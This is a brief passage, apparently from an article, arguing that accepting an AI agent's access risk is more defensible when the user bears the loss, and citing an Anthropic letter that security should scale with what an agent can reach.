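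Accepting the risk is easiest to defend when the person who benefits also bears the loss. A programmer who gives an agent full access to a personal laptop mostly risks their own files. The retailer would be risking its customers' accounts, and the customers have no say in how much access the agent gets. Anthropic's letter says that a coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs less protection than an agent that can change live systems, and that security should increase with what an agent can reach.
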